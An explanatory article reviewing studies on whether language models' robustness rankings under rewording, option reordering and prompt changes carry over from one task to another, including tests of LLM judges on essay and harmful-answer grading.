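# Does a model's robustness ranking on one task predict its ranking on others?

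## What is a robustness ranking, and what would it mean for it to transfer?

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that produces text in reply to a written request, or prompt. A model may answer the same question differently when the question is reworded or its answer options are reordered, and some models change their answers more than others do. A robustness ranking lists models from those that change their answers least to those that change them most, much as an accuracy ranking lists them by how many questions they get right.

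Many robustness rankings come from multiple-choice exams, which are easy to score. But people usually use models for other work, such as grading essays, answering customers or carrying out long jobs with software tools. Anyone who uses an exam-based ranking to pick a model for that work assumes that robustness carries over from one kind of task to another. This assumption has to be tested, which is difficult because researchers define robustness in several ways that do not always agree.

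### One question in six wordings

In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat a passage of mathematics and asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. The correct answer is no, but the model answered yes. The researchers then altered the question without changing its meaning. The model answered no when the question began with a capital letter and had no question mark, but yes when they put the question mark back. It answered no when the question was all in capitals, and yes to two paraphrases.

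Each of these alterations is a perturbation, a change to the input that should not change the correct answer. The example pulls apart three properties that people often run together:

- Accuracy is how often the answer is right. On the original wording it is zero, and over all six wordings it is two in six.
- Repeatability is whether the model gives the same answer when it gets exactly the same input again. Models normally choose each next word partly at random, so reruns can differ. Ackerman and colleagues switched that randomness off by having the model take the likeliest word at every step, so a rerun of any one wording should give the same answer as before. As *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) argues, the variation that survives this setting comes from the model itself and not from the random draw.
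- Robustness is whether the answer, or the score, holds steady under perturbations. Here it does not.

Consistency is the general term for giving the same answer when it should be the same, whether or not that answer is correct. If Llama 2 Chat had answered yes to all six wordings, it would have been perfectly robust even though all six answers were wrong.

A model can be consistent across wordings and still be inaccurate. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3 32B, on paraphrased questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B got the same grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) under every wording for about 96% of the questions, but its accuracy was only 0.9% and it mostly declined to answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della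 Mea and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a study of 34 models. Among models of up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of -0.51), while among larger models consistency and accuracy rose together (0.79). Four of the weakest models had identical accuracies on all six of the study's exams, all close to the 25% that guessing would give, as would be expected if each of them returned the same option number whatever the question.

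The distinctions still matter for newer models, although these are far more accurate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 current models six times on each of 544 simple questions, which come in families of four close variants. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91.2% of single tries. Its chance of being right four times out of four on the same question averaged 87.8%, and its chance of doing so on all four variants in a family was 63.0%. Most of that last drop comes from requiring success on four questions instead of one, since four independent questions at 87.8% each would give 59%. These figures count only correct answers, and the variants in a family can have different correct answers, so the figures mix accuracy with consistency.

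### Turning steadiness into a number

The strictest common measure is the share of items that a model answers identically under every variant. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, give each item a value c, which is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if any of them differs, and average over the N items:

identical-answer share = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

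A model that gives the same answer to every wording of 7 questions out of 10 scores 0.7, whether or not those answers are right. The derivative question would add nothing to Llama 2 Chat's score, because only four of its six answers agreed. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* uses a less strict measure, the fraction of wordings that get the most common answer, which here is 4/6, or 0.67. Adding wordings can lower the strict share but never raise it, and Lunardi and colleagues found that it fell with each paraphrase they added. Strict shares from two tests are therefore comparable only if the tests use the same number and kind of variants.

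Neither version needs an answer key. The measure in Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), *What Did I Do Wrong?*, doesn't need one either. It is the entropy of the answers, scaled to run from 0 (always one answer) to 1 (all possible answers equally common). A four-to-two split between yes and no scores 0.92. Errica and colleagues call this "sensitivity" and use "consistency" to mean how alike a model's predictions are for different items of the same class. Readers who compare papers therefore have to go by the formula rather than the name.

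A second measure is the score spread, the standard deviation of a model's score on one task across prompts or runs. With accuracies A₁ to A_K under K prompts and a mean of Ā:

score spread = √( Σ(Aₖ − Ā)² / K )

Accuracies of 68, 72, 68 and 72% under four prompts have a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A lower standard deviation means the model's accuracy is steadier across prompts. But this measure uses total scores, so opposite changes on individual questions can cancel out. Faghih and colleagues found an example in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on the original wordings and 16.9% again when they took its most common grade for each question across all wordings, yet the two grades differed on 23% of the questions. *RoParQ* (2025) avoids this by calculating the standard deviation within each question and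 then averaging across questions.

The third measure compares accuracy after perturbation with accuracy before it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define it as

accuracy ratio = min( perturbed accuracy / original accuracy, 1 )

so a model that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90. They use it for agents, meaning models that carry out a task over many steps with tools, and they score repeated runs of an unchanged task separately, as the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. The cap at 1 means that a model that improves under perturbation scores the same as one that does not move.

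Ackerman and colleagues object to a measure closely related to this ratio, the drop rate, which is 1 minus the uncapped ratio for each item. It treats equal falls and rises differently, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as 0.875, while the reverse rise counts as -7. It is also undefined when the original score is zero and a later one is not, as happened with the derivative question. Their alternative is Cohen's h, a standard effect size, which after scaling gives -0.5 for the fall from 0.8 to 0.1 and +0.5 for the reverse.

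The last measure looks only at what the model got right to begin with:

retention = items correct at first and still correct after rewording / items correct at first

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and 68 of those 80 answers stay correct after the questions are reworded. Its retention, the share of correct answers that stay correct, is 68/80, or 0.85. If the model also gets right 6 questions it had missed, its new accuracy is 74%. Its accuracy ratio, new accuracy divided by original accuracy, is then 0.925, which is higher than retention because it includes the 6 gains. Faghih and colleagues report one minus retention, and count an item as still correct when the most common grade across its wordings is "correct". For a weak model, retention is calculated from only a few items because the model answered few correctly to begin with.

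These choices can determine which of two models appears steadier. The figures below for Qwen-3 4B and GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA come from the same study, except for the ratio, which is calculated from them.

| | Qwen-3 4B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | 35.7% | 76.3% |
| Average accuracy over all wordings | 38.6% | 73.7% |
| Accuracy ratio, capped at 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Questions with the same grade under every wording | 52.6% | 79.0% |

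Qwen-3 4B is more robust than GPT-4.1 by the accuracy ratio, since rewording did not lower its total score, but GPT-4.1 leads by 26 points on the share of questions whose grade stayed the same. Both results are correct, so a robustness ranking always applies to one task and one measure. If a comparison between tasks also changes the measure, any difference in ranking may be due only to that change.

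### When a ranking transfers

Transfer is the degree to which the robustness ranking on one task predicts the ranking on another. The tasks may be two exams of the same format, or they may belong to different task types, meaning kinds of work with their own input, answer format and scoring. The usual yardstick is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree fully, about 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when one reverses the other. For n models without ties, with d the difference between a model's two ranks:

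ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Take four invented models and three tasks. The cells hold the identical-answer share, with the rank in brackets.

| | Multiple choice | Short factual answers | Essay grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% (1) | 90% (1) | 58% (4) |
| Model B | 88% (2) | 81% (3) | 71% (1) |
| Model C | 85% (3) | 84% (2) | 66% (2) |
| Model D | 80% (4) | 77% (4) | 63% (3) |

With four models, the formula reduces to 1 − Σd²/10. Between multiple choice and short answers, only B and C trade places, so Σd² = 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and ρ = 0.8. Between multiple choice and essay grading, Σd² = 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12 and ρ = -0.2. Between short answers and essay grading, Σd² = 9 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 14 and ρ = -0.4. The ranking transfers well between the two question-answering tasks but not to grading. A buyer who chose model A to grade essays because it ranked first on multiple choice would get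 the least robust grader of the four.

With so few models, a single one can change the coefficient a lot. Removing model A raises ρ between multiple choice and essay grading from -0.2 to 1, because B, C and D stand in the same order on both tasks. Even a ρ of 0.8 is weak evidence that rankings transfer, since two random orderings of four models agree at least that well one time in six. Averaging over tasks doesn't solve the problem, because it can hide a failure on one task. A and B both average 80% across the table, even though A collapses on one of the three tasks.

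### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Papers on this subject make three different claims, and evidence for one often passes for evidence about another.

The best-known evidence that accuracy rankings change little when questions are paraphrased comes from Lunardi and colleagues. They took nearly 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, had GPT-4o mini paraphrase almost every one five times, and tested 34 models, from the tiny BLOOM-560M to Mistral Large. Most models lost accuracy. On MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, 28 did worse on the paraphrases, 5 stayed about level and 1 improved. But the models' order barely changed. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was above 0.9 between the original and paraphrased rankings on every benchmark, and a tau of 0.9 means that about 95% of model pairs keep their order.

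The models' wide range of ability helps keep the ranking stable. Average accuracy ran from 24% to 87%, and a loss of a few points cannot reorder models that far apart. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared only six Llama and Qwen models and used a wider range of perturbations. A single perturbation changed the accuracy ranking in 63% of cases, though one swap between neighbours counts as a change and still leaves Spearman's coefficient for six models at 0.94. When the prompt contained no worked examples, adding stray quotation marks and line breaks around it lowered the average correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67. So accuracy rankings hold up well under paraphrase when the models differ widely in ability, and less well when the models are close and the perturbation adds stray characters.

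A stable accuracy ranking does not show whether robustness rankings transfer. Three models could score about 90%, 70% and 50% on every wording of every exam, so their accuracy order would never change. The model whose scores varied most across wordings could still be a different one on each exam.

There is good evidence that average robustness differs between tasks, but this is a separate claim from whether rankings differ. Lunardi and colleagues found that models changed their answers more often on RACE, a reading-comprehension exam, and on OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, than on the other four benchmarks. All 18 newer models that Kelly and colleagues tested were less reliable on vision questions than on mathematical and algorithmic ones. If all models lost the same amount on the harder task, their order would not change. In the invented table, every model is less steady at essay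 grading than at multiple choice, by about 22 points on average. The ranking changes because A loses 34 points and B only 17. Statisticians call this unevenness a model-by-task interaction.

For robustness rankings to transfer, they must agree across tasks. To test whether they do, researchers have to score the same models with the same measure on at least two tasks and compare the rankings. Results from Kelly and colleagues hint that the rankings may differ. Gemini 4 Hydrogen came joint fifth of the 18 models on mathematical and algorithmic questions, with 93.3% of question families right on every try, but twelfth on vision questions, with 47.9%. However, the margins of error are wide, and a measure that counts only correct answers cannot distinguish inconsistent answers from poor vision.

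## Does a model that answers one exam steadily answer other exams steadily?

Steadiness on one exam only partly predicts steadiness on others. When researchers test the same models in the same way on several exams, the steadiest and least steady models often keep their ranks, while the ranks of those in between change. But in one study of 23 models, the robustness ranking on one exam was almost unrelated to the ranking on another.

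### Thirteen models under ten system prompts

Most applications put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's input, and developers revise these instructions often. In *CreditAudit*, Song, An and colleagues (February 2026) measured how far such revisions move a model's score. They wrote ten system prompts that a developer might plausibly use. One asked for only the option letter, while others asked for brevity or careful checking. They ran 13 models under every prompt on three multiple-choice exams: GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; TruthfulQA; and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

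Each prompt had a matching version for each exam, and every model answered the same questions, so only the exam changed. The average score across models was nearly the same under all ten prompts, so no prompt was much harder overall than the rest.

The table gives each model's score spread in percentage points, with its rank in brackets (1 is the steadiest).

| Model | GPQA | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro |
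|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1.6 Flash | 1.91 (1) | 2.72 (7=) | 1.49 (3) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.95 (2) | 1.85 (4) | 2.71 (6) |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.15 (3) | 3.40 (11) | 2.90 (7) |
| Kimi K2 | 2.33 (4) | 1.90 (5) | 3.06 (8) |
| Seed 1.6 | 2.53 (5) | 1.42 (1) | 1.29 (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.67 (6) | 1.51 (2) | 1.25 (1) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.27 (7) | 2.72 (7=) | 3.17 (9) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.59 (8) | 1.58 (3) | 3.47 (10) |
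| GLM-4.5 Air | 3.74 (9) | 2.69 (6) | 1.75 (5) |
| GLM-4.5 | 3.77 (10) | 3.45 (12) | 3.84 (11) |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.03 (11) | 3.33 (10) | 4.92 (12) |
| DeepSeek-chat-v3-0324 | 4.39 (12) | 3.53 (13) | 1.51 (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.78 (13) | 2.81 (9) | 11.07 (13) |

*CreditAudit* does not correlate models' steadiness rankings across exams, but Spearman's formula applied to its published spreads gives 0.45 between GPQA and TruthfulQA, 0.52 between GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and 0.43 between TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro. The 13 models form 78 pairs, and the steadier model on one exam is also the steadier on another in 49 to 56 of them, or about two in three, depending on the exams. Unrelated rankings would agree on about 39 pairs, or half. The models' average scores correlate more strongly, at 0.59, 0.82 and 0.66 for the same pairs of exams. All of these coefficients are uncertain, because there are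 only 13 models and the whole-number scores suggest just 100 questions per exam.

Individual models' steadiness rankings change a lot from one exam to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first on MMLU-Pro and second on TruthfulQA but sixth on GPQA, where its score ranged from 62% to 72% depending on the prompt. DeepSeek-chat-v3-0324 ranks fourth on MMLU-Pro, where it scored between 55% and 59% under all ten prompts. It ranks second to last on GPQA, where it scored between 40% and 53%, and last on TruthfulQA. Qwen3 32B ranks third on GPQA and eleventh on TruthfulQA. The rankings agree more at the extremes, with Seed 1.6 in the top five and GLM-4.5 and Llama 3 8B in the bottom four on every exam.

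Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the least steady model on two of the three exams, did badly under different prompts on different exams. On MMLU-Pro it scored between 71% and 77% under eight of the prompts, but 51% and 45% under the other two. Those two prompts produced its best scores on TruthfulQA, 81% and 83%, so a developer who chose a prompt by testing on TruthfulQA alone would have picked one of its two worst for MMLU-Pro. On GPQA its lowest scores came under two other prompts, one of which had produced its best MMLU-Pro score.

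### Shuffling the answer options

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, tested much newer models in October 2026 and perturbed the order of the answer options instead. Their main subject was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. Jev takes a question and a list of candidate answers and returns a probability for each candidate, rather than writing text. Since it only chooses from a list, one might expect the order of the list to affect it less than it affects a general language model.

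The researchers compared two versions of Jev with six language models, all set to low reasoning effort: GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash. They also tested twelve imitations of Jev by other developers. The main test used 1,200 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam across many disciplines, and 500 from LEXam, a set of law exam questions with 4 to 32 options each. Every model saw each question eight times, with the options in the original order, in reverse and in six random orders. Each option kept its label when it moved, and a model counted as changing its choice only if it picked a different answer, regardless of its position.

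DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was less steady than both versions of Jev on LEXam but steadier than both on SuperGPQA. On LEXam, DeepSeek changed its choice at least once on 48.0% of the questions, compared with 39.8% and 42.0% for the two Jev versions. GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were steadier than Jev on both exams, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash were less steady on both. Qwen and GLM were much further from Jev on LEXam than DeepSeek was, changing their choice on 62.8% and 77.0% of the questions.

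Whether Jev or DeepSeek is steadier also depends on the part of the exam. DeepSeek was less steady than Jev on LEXam as a whole, but it was steadier on the questions with 32 options, where it changed 64.8% of its choices and Jev changed 68.0% to 73.6%. Each option count has its own set of questions, so the number of options may not be the cause of this difference.

Jev 1.13 and Jev 1.14, two versions of one product, ranked in opposite orders on two exams. On LEXam, Jev 1.14 did better, with 17.9% of its initially correct answers turning wrong in at least one later order (one minus retention), against 21.7% for Jev 1.13. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions, Jev 1.14 did worse, losing 22.1% against 16.4%. The GPQA Diamond difference is only 31 lost answers against 24, so it could easily be chance. The best and worst language models are further apart. On GPQA Diamond,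 GPT-6.1-sol lost 3.3% of its correct answers and GLM-5.3-Flash lost 44.9%. On the 487 questions from the main test that all eight models first answered correctly, GPT-6.1-sol again lost the fewest (1.6%) and GLM-5.3-Flash the most (30.4%).

Difficulty affected the models unequally. On the hard SuperGPQA questions, Jev lost 53.9% to 54.6% of its initially correct answers, so a correct first answer was more likely to become wrong in some later order than to stay correct in all eight. Five of the language models lost between 14.1% and 36.2% of theirs, and GLM-5.3-Flash lost 59.5%. The two versions of Jev changed their choice on 27.5% and 31.0% of the easy questions, and that share roughly doubled, to between 60.8% and 62.5%, when the questions were hard. No language model's share rose as much, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's fell. The number of options does not explain the pattern, since Jev's losses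 also rose among questions with exactly ten options, from 15.7–20.1% on easy questions to 50.0–53.4% on hard ones. A ranking made on easy questions would therefore overstate Jev's robustness on hard ones, even if the subject matter and format stayed the same.

Song, Zheng and colleagues also sent each question eight times in its original order to measure repeatability. Jev beat all six language models, giving the same answer every time on 83.6% to 84.9% of the questions. GLM-5.3-Flash did so on only 42.1%, which means that much of its apparent sensitivity to option order is variation that occurs even when the order stays the same. One of the imitations, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, gave the same answer every time on every question, yet it lost 23.2% of its correct answers when the options were shuffled. So a ranking by repeatability can differ from a ranking by robustness on the same questions,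 and buyers who only rerun their tests will not detect sensitivity to option order.

### From choosing an option to writing an answer

All the exams so far are multiple choice. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) also used MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems for which the model must write its own answer. They tested nine open models from 2024 on MATH, MMLU-Pro and AGIEval, which collects questions from admission tests such as the SAT and LSAT. They varied the prompt (ten versions), the random seed (five runs) and, for the two multiple-choice exams, the order of the options.

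Their measure, the consistency rate, is the share of pairs of answers to the same question that agree, averaged over questions. In the earlier derivative question, four of the six wordings got one answer and two got the other. Of the 15 possible pairs, 7 agree (6 among the four matching answers and 1 between the other two), so the rate is 7/15, or 0.47. The table gives the rates as percentages, combined over all the variations, with ranks in brackets.

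| Model | AGIEval | MMLU-Pro | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 87.3 (1) | 81.5 (1) | 71.1 (1) |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.3 (2) | 73.5 (5) | 50.4 (7) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.7 (3) | 74.3 (3) | 67.0 (4) |
| Qwen-2 72B | 80.7 (4) | 74.2 (4) | 68.6 (3) |
| Mistral Large 123B | 76.2 (5) | 74.7 (2) | 70.6 (2) |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 69.1 (6) | 57.4 (7) | 49.4 (8) |
| Qwen-2 7B | 66.9 (7) | 57.5 (6) | 61.0 (5) |
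| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3 (8) | 53.8 (8) | 52.1 (6) |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 60.0 (9) | 52.6 (9) | 38.2 (9) |

In *SCORE*, average consistency falls from 74% on AGIEval to 67% on MMLU-Pro and 59% on MATH. Lunardi and colleagues found similar levels across their six multiple-choice exams, where the average model gave the same answer under every wording for about 70% to 85% of the questions. Part of the fall in *SCORE* has little to do with the models, because two wrong answers are less likely to match by accident when more answers are possible. AGIEval questions have at most five options and MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten, while a written answer on MATH can be almost anything.

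The fall also varies widely between models, which changes the ranking. Between AGIEval and MATH, Mistral Large loses 5.6 points and Llama 3 70B loses 31.9. Llama 3 70B and its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, are within a point of each other on both multiple-choice exams, but the newer model leads by almost 17 points on MATH. The missing option-order test on MATH cannot explain the change in ranking, because Llama 3 70B still drops from joint second on AGIEval to sixth on MATH when only the ten prompts are counted.

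Spearman's formula, which Nalbandyan and colleagues do not apply, gives a correlation of 0.83 between AGIEval and MMLU-Pro, 0.60 between AGIEval and MATH, and 0.90 between MMLU-Pro and MATH. These are higher than the correlations from *CreditAudit*, but much of the agreement comes from comparing large models with small ones. Among the five largest models, the correlation drops to 0.10 between AGIEval and MMLU-Pro and to 0 between AGIEval and MATH, but stays at 0.90 between MMLU-Pro and MATH. Four of those five models are within 1.2 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, so their order there means little. Even so, the large models' order on AGIEval would have been almost no help in predicting their order on the other two exams.

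The choice of measure matters even more. When models are ranked by the gap between their best and worst accuracy, the rankings on AGIEval and MMLU-Pro have a correlation of 0.73, but the MATH ranking has a correlation of -0.30 with AGIEval and -0.10 with MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.1 405B has the narrowest gap on both multiple-choice exams but only the seventh narrowest on MATH. The MATH ranking differs partly because MATH has no answer options to reorder, and reordering them is a large source of variation on the other two exams. It also differs because changes in individual answers can cancel out in the total score. Yi-1.5 34B has the narrowest gap on MATH, 2 points, although two of its answers to the same problem agree only about half the time.

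In this study, models that are more repeatable on one exam tend to be more repeatable on the others. When only the random seed changes, the correlations between exams are 0.98, 0.78 and 0.83. The smallest model, Qwen-2 7B, has low accuracy on both multiple-choice exams but is the most repeatable on them, and it ranks third in repeatability on MATH.

### Synonyms in three kinds of question

The weakest evidence for transfer comes from the study with the most varied tasks. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (February 2026) tested 23 models, from the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 to Qwen3 235B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The three tasks were MMLU; SQuAD, in which the model finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage; and AMEGA, which has 135 open questions about clinical cases and uses a language model to grade the written answers against medical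 guidelines. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the text of each task with synonyms and, separately, with altered sentence structure, such as passive verbs in place of active ones.

Synonyms lowered scores more than altered structure did. On MMLU, the average model lost 7.7 points of accuracy with synonyms and 1.6 with altered structure. The models' ranking by score hardly changed between the original and synonym versions of MMLU (Kendall's tau of 0.98), and changed a little more on SQuAD (0.93) and AMEGA (0.89).

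The robustness rankings, however, differed from task to task. Kostić and colleagues compared each model's loss with its size and found that larger models lost more on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84) but less on SQuAD and AMEGA (-0.47 and -0.67). These opposite effects make the MMLU robustness ranking unlikely to match the other two. Ranking the 23 models by their published losses under synonyms gives a Spearman correlation of 0.16 between MMLU and SQuAD (scored by exact matches), -0.12 between MMLU and AMEGA, and -0.20 between SQuAD and AMEGA. GPT-5 nano had the largest loss on MMLU, 10.2 points, but the fifth smallest on SQuAD. Gemini 2.5 Flash was in the middle on MMLU but among the three steadiest models on both other tasks.

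The finding that larger models are less robust on MMLU needs two qualifications. First, the smallest models scored too low on the original questions to lose much. Gemma 3 270M scored 13.3%, below what guessing would give, and Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7%, about the level of guessing. Second, the loss does not grow steadily with size when measured as a share of the original score. Qwen3 235B lost 11% of its score and Qwen3 4B lost 15%. The largest Mistral and GPT-OSS models also lost slightly smaller shares than the smallest ones in their families, but the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model lost a larger share (12%) than the 4-billion-parameter one (10%).

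The other qualification is that a synonym can remove a technical term that a model relied on. In an example from the paper, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". This makes the question harder for a model that knew the name but not for one that was guessing. On MMLU, the test may therefore partly measure how much a model relied on knowing technical terms, which would make knowledgeable models look fragile.

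These objections weaken the claim about size more than the result about transfer. Without the three models that scored below 40% on MMLU, the rank correlations between the tasks are still close to zero (-0.02, 0.14 and -0.06). Random error also pulls these correlations toward zero, because many of the losses on AMEGA are too small to distinguish from chance.

### Opinion questions, and other perturbations

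A model can be more or less consistent in answering survey questions, even though they have no correct answer. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, July 2026) compared three exams with three sets of questions about opinions and values, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. It reported results for one model each from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, without giving the versions. The share of prompt variants that drew the most common answer averaged 0.849 on the exams and 0.787 on the opinion questions, and all four models were less consistent on the opinion questions.

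The gap was almost nil for near-synonyms (0.938 against 0.933), wide for layout changes (0.873 against 0.743), and widest for reordered options (0.485 against 0.328). Both scores for reordered options are remarkably low. The paper's method section explains how the researchers mapped new option labels back to the original ones, but doesn't describe this step for reordered options. If the scoring compared letters rather than the options they stood for, a model that kept choosing the same opinion would count as inconsistent.

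Kamal and colleagues conclude that robustness is not a single trait of a model. Their statistical test supports part of this by showing that models differ in which perturbations affect them, as do datasets. But the test has no term for the model-by-task interaction, which determines whether robustness transfers between tasks. For that they rely on average scores. Llama and Mistral are highly stable on several exams but much less stable on opinion questions with reordered options, while Qwen is generally the most stable of the four models when options are reordered.

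Larger studies also show that models differ in which perturbations hurt them. Romanou and colleagues measured how many points eight models lost, on average over six multiple-choice exams, under the worst perturbation of each kind. With stray characters around the prompt, GPT-5 lost only 0.8 points, the least of any model, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6, the most. With paraphrases, GPT-5 lost the most, 5.7 points, and Llama 3.1 8B lost nothing. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more fragile than usual.) The exams were the same in both cases, so a robustness ranking can change sharply even when the task stays the same. Developers therefore learn little about how a model will handle users' paraphrases by testing it with stray characters, even on the right exam.

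## Can the steadiest judge on most grading tasks be the weakest on a hard one?

Yes, this happened in one small test of LLM judges, which are language models that grade or compare the outputs of other models. RAND, an American research organisation, published the test in March 2026. Of the four judges tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the steadiest at recognising harmful answers and the least steady at grading student essays. But when judges are ranked by how well they resist one perturbation, swapping the order of two answers, the rankings agree well from one benchmark to another.

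### How researchers test a judge

Some judges pick the better of two answers, and others give a single answer a verdict or a score. The standard test for the first kind is to swap the order of the answers. In an example from *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), the task is to find two rhymes for "Moon", and the response "Soon, Loon" appears as Response A in one prompt and as Response B in another. A judge that picks Response A both times has preferred each response once, so it chose by position rather than content.

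To test a judge that reads one answer at a time, researchers add blank lines or extra spaces to the answer, or paraphrase, lengthen or shorten it without changing its content. The score should stay the same. They may also submit an unchanged answer several times to measure how much the score varies.

A judge that approves everything would pass all of these single-answer tests, because its verdict never changes. Researchers therefore also plant errors, for instance by rewriting a good answer so that it breaks the grading rules, and check whether the verdict changes.

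The RAND study scores its judges against the correct verdict, so a judge loses points even if it is wrong in the same way every time.

### Essays, harmful answers and agent transcripts

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present RAND's software for generating such tests and try it on four benchmarks. PERSUADE contains argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 12, which the judge scores from 1 to 6. On FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a model's answer is harmful. FORTRESS focuses on national security and public safety. AgentHarm contains records of agents that received harmful requests.

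The researchers ran seven or eight tests on each benchmark except AgentHarm and recorded how often each judge gave the expected verdict in each test. The table gives the standard deviation of those scores across the tests, in percentage points, with ranks in brackets (1 is the steadiest).

| Judge | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.82 (1) | 11.13 (1) | 17.18 (4) |
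| GPT-4o | 13.09 (2) | 14.88 (2) | 16.61 (3) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.27 (3) | 16.33 (3) | 15.05 (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.25 (4) | 17.17 (4) | 11.10 (1) |

The judges ranked in the same order on FORTRESS and HarmBench and in the reverse order on PERSUADE, so the rank correlations are 1 and -1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the least accurate judge of essays, giving the expected score 37.3% of the time on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate at 53.2%.

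Dev and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the specific task, but their evidence is thin. They report only ten items per test, so one changed verdict moves a score by ten points, and the reversal may be chance. Some tests must have been larger, because a few scores, such as 77.42%, are impossible with ten items. PERSUADE also had a different mix of tests. It had no planted violations but included essays written to fit each score level. The judges averaged 68% on those essays and 35% to 60% on the other tests. One easy test raises a judge's standard deviation even if the judge is steady on the rest.

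A judge with a small standard deviation can still be inaccurate. Claude was steady on HarmBench but had the lowest average accuracy of the four judges, 60.5%. On PERSUADE, the judges gave the expected score to unchanged copies of essays only 37.5% of the time, about as often as to essays with altered spacing (35% to 52.5%). Most of their errors on essays were therefore not caused by the formatting.

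For AgentHarm, the researchers edited sixteen transcripts so that the agent broke the grading rules and sixteen so that it followed them. They used Claude Opus 4.5 instead of Sonnet 4.5 as a judge because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted the score it returned. The results therefore don't show whether Sonnet's ranking carries over to this benchmark.

| Judge | Violations caught | Compliant transcripts passed | Correct overall |
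|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 90.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 90.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 81.3% |

Opus and Gemini were equally accurate overall, but Opus missed violations while Gemini flagged compliant transcripts. There were so few transcripts that only three verdicts separate the best and worst judges. These tests also measure accuracy rather than robustness, since each edit was designed to make a particular verdict correct.

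### Why a six-level score is harder to keep stable

A six-level scale has five boundaries between neighbouring scores, while a yes-or-no verdict has one. Suppose adding blank lines to an essay moves a judge's unrounded score from 3.4 to 3.6. The rounded score rises from 3 to 4, but a verdict on whether the essay deserves at least a 3 would be yes both times.

RAND's scoring makes the task harder because it counts only exact matches. On the essays written to fit each score level, the judges gave the exact score 58% to 77% of the time, but their average error was only 0.23 to 0.48 points.

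In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how much the scale matters. They tested 25 judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3, and reworded the instruction to the judge while leaving the graded text alone. Across four tasks, the judges answered yes or no to whether a statement was factually correct, rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, chose which of two passages was more relevant to a query, and chose the better of two responses.

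Each judge graded every item twice under each of two wordings, so the researchers could subtract the disagreement that occurs even when the wording stays the same. After that subtraction, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 points on coherence and 5.7 points on factuality. When the researchers merged the five ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss on coherence shrank to 7.4 points. So about three-fifths of the loss came from using five levels instead of two, although coherence remained the least stable task.

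A two-level scale can also hide instability. If rewording makes a judge less sure of a yes but doesn't change its answer to no, the verdict counts as consistent. Switching from scores to yes-or-no verdicts will therefore make a judge look steadier even when its assessment changes just as much.
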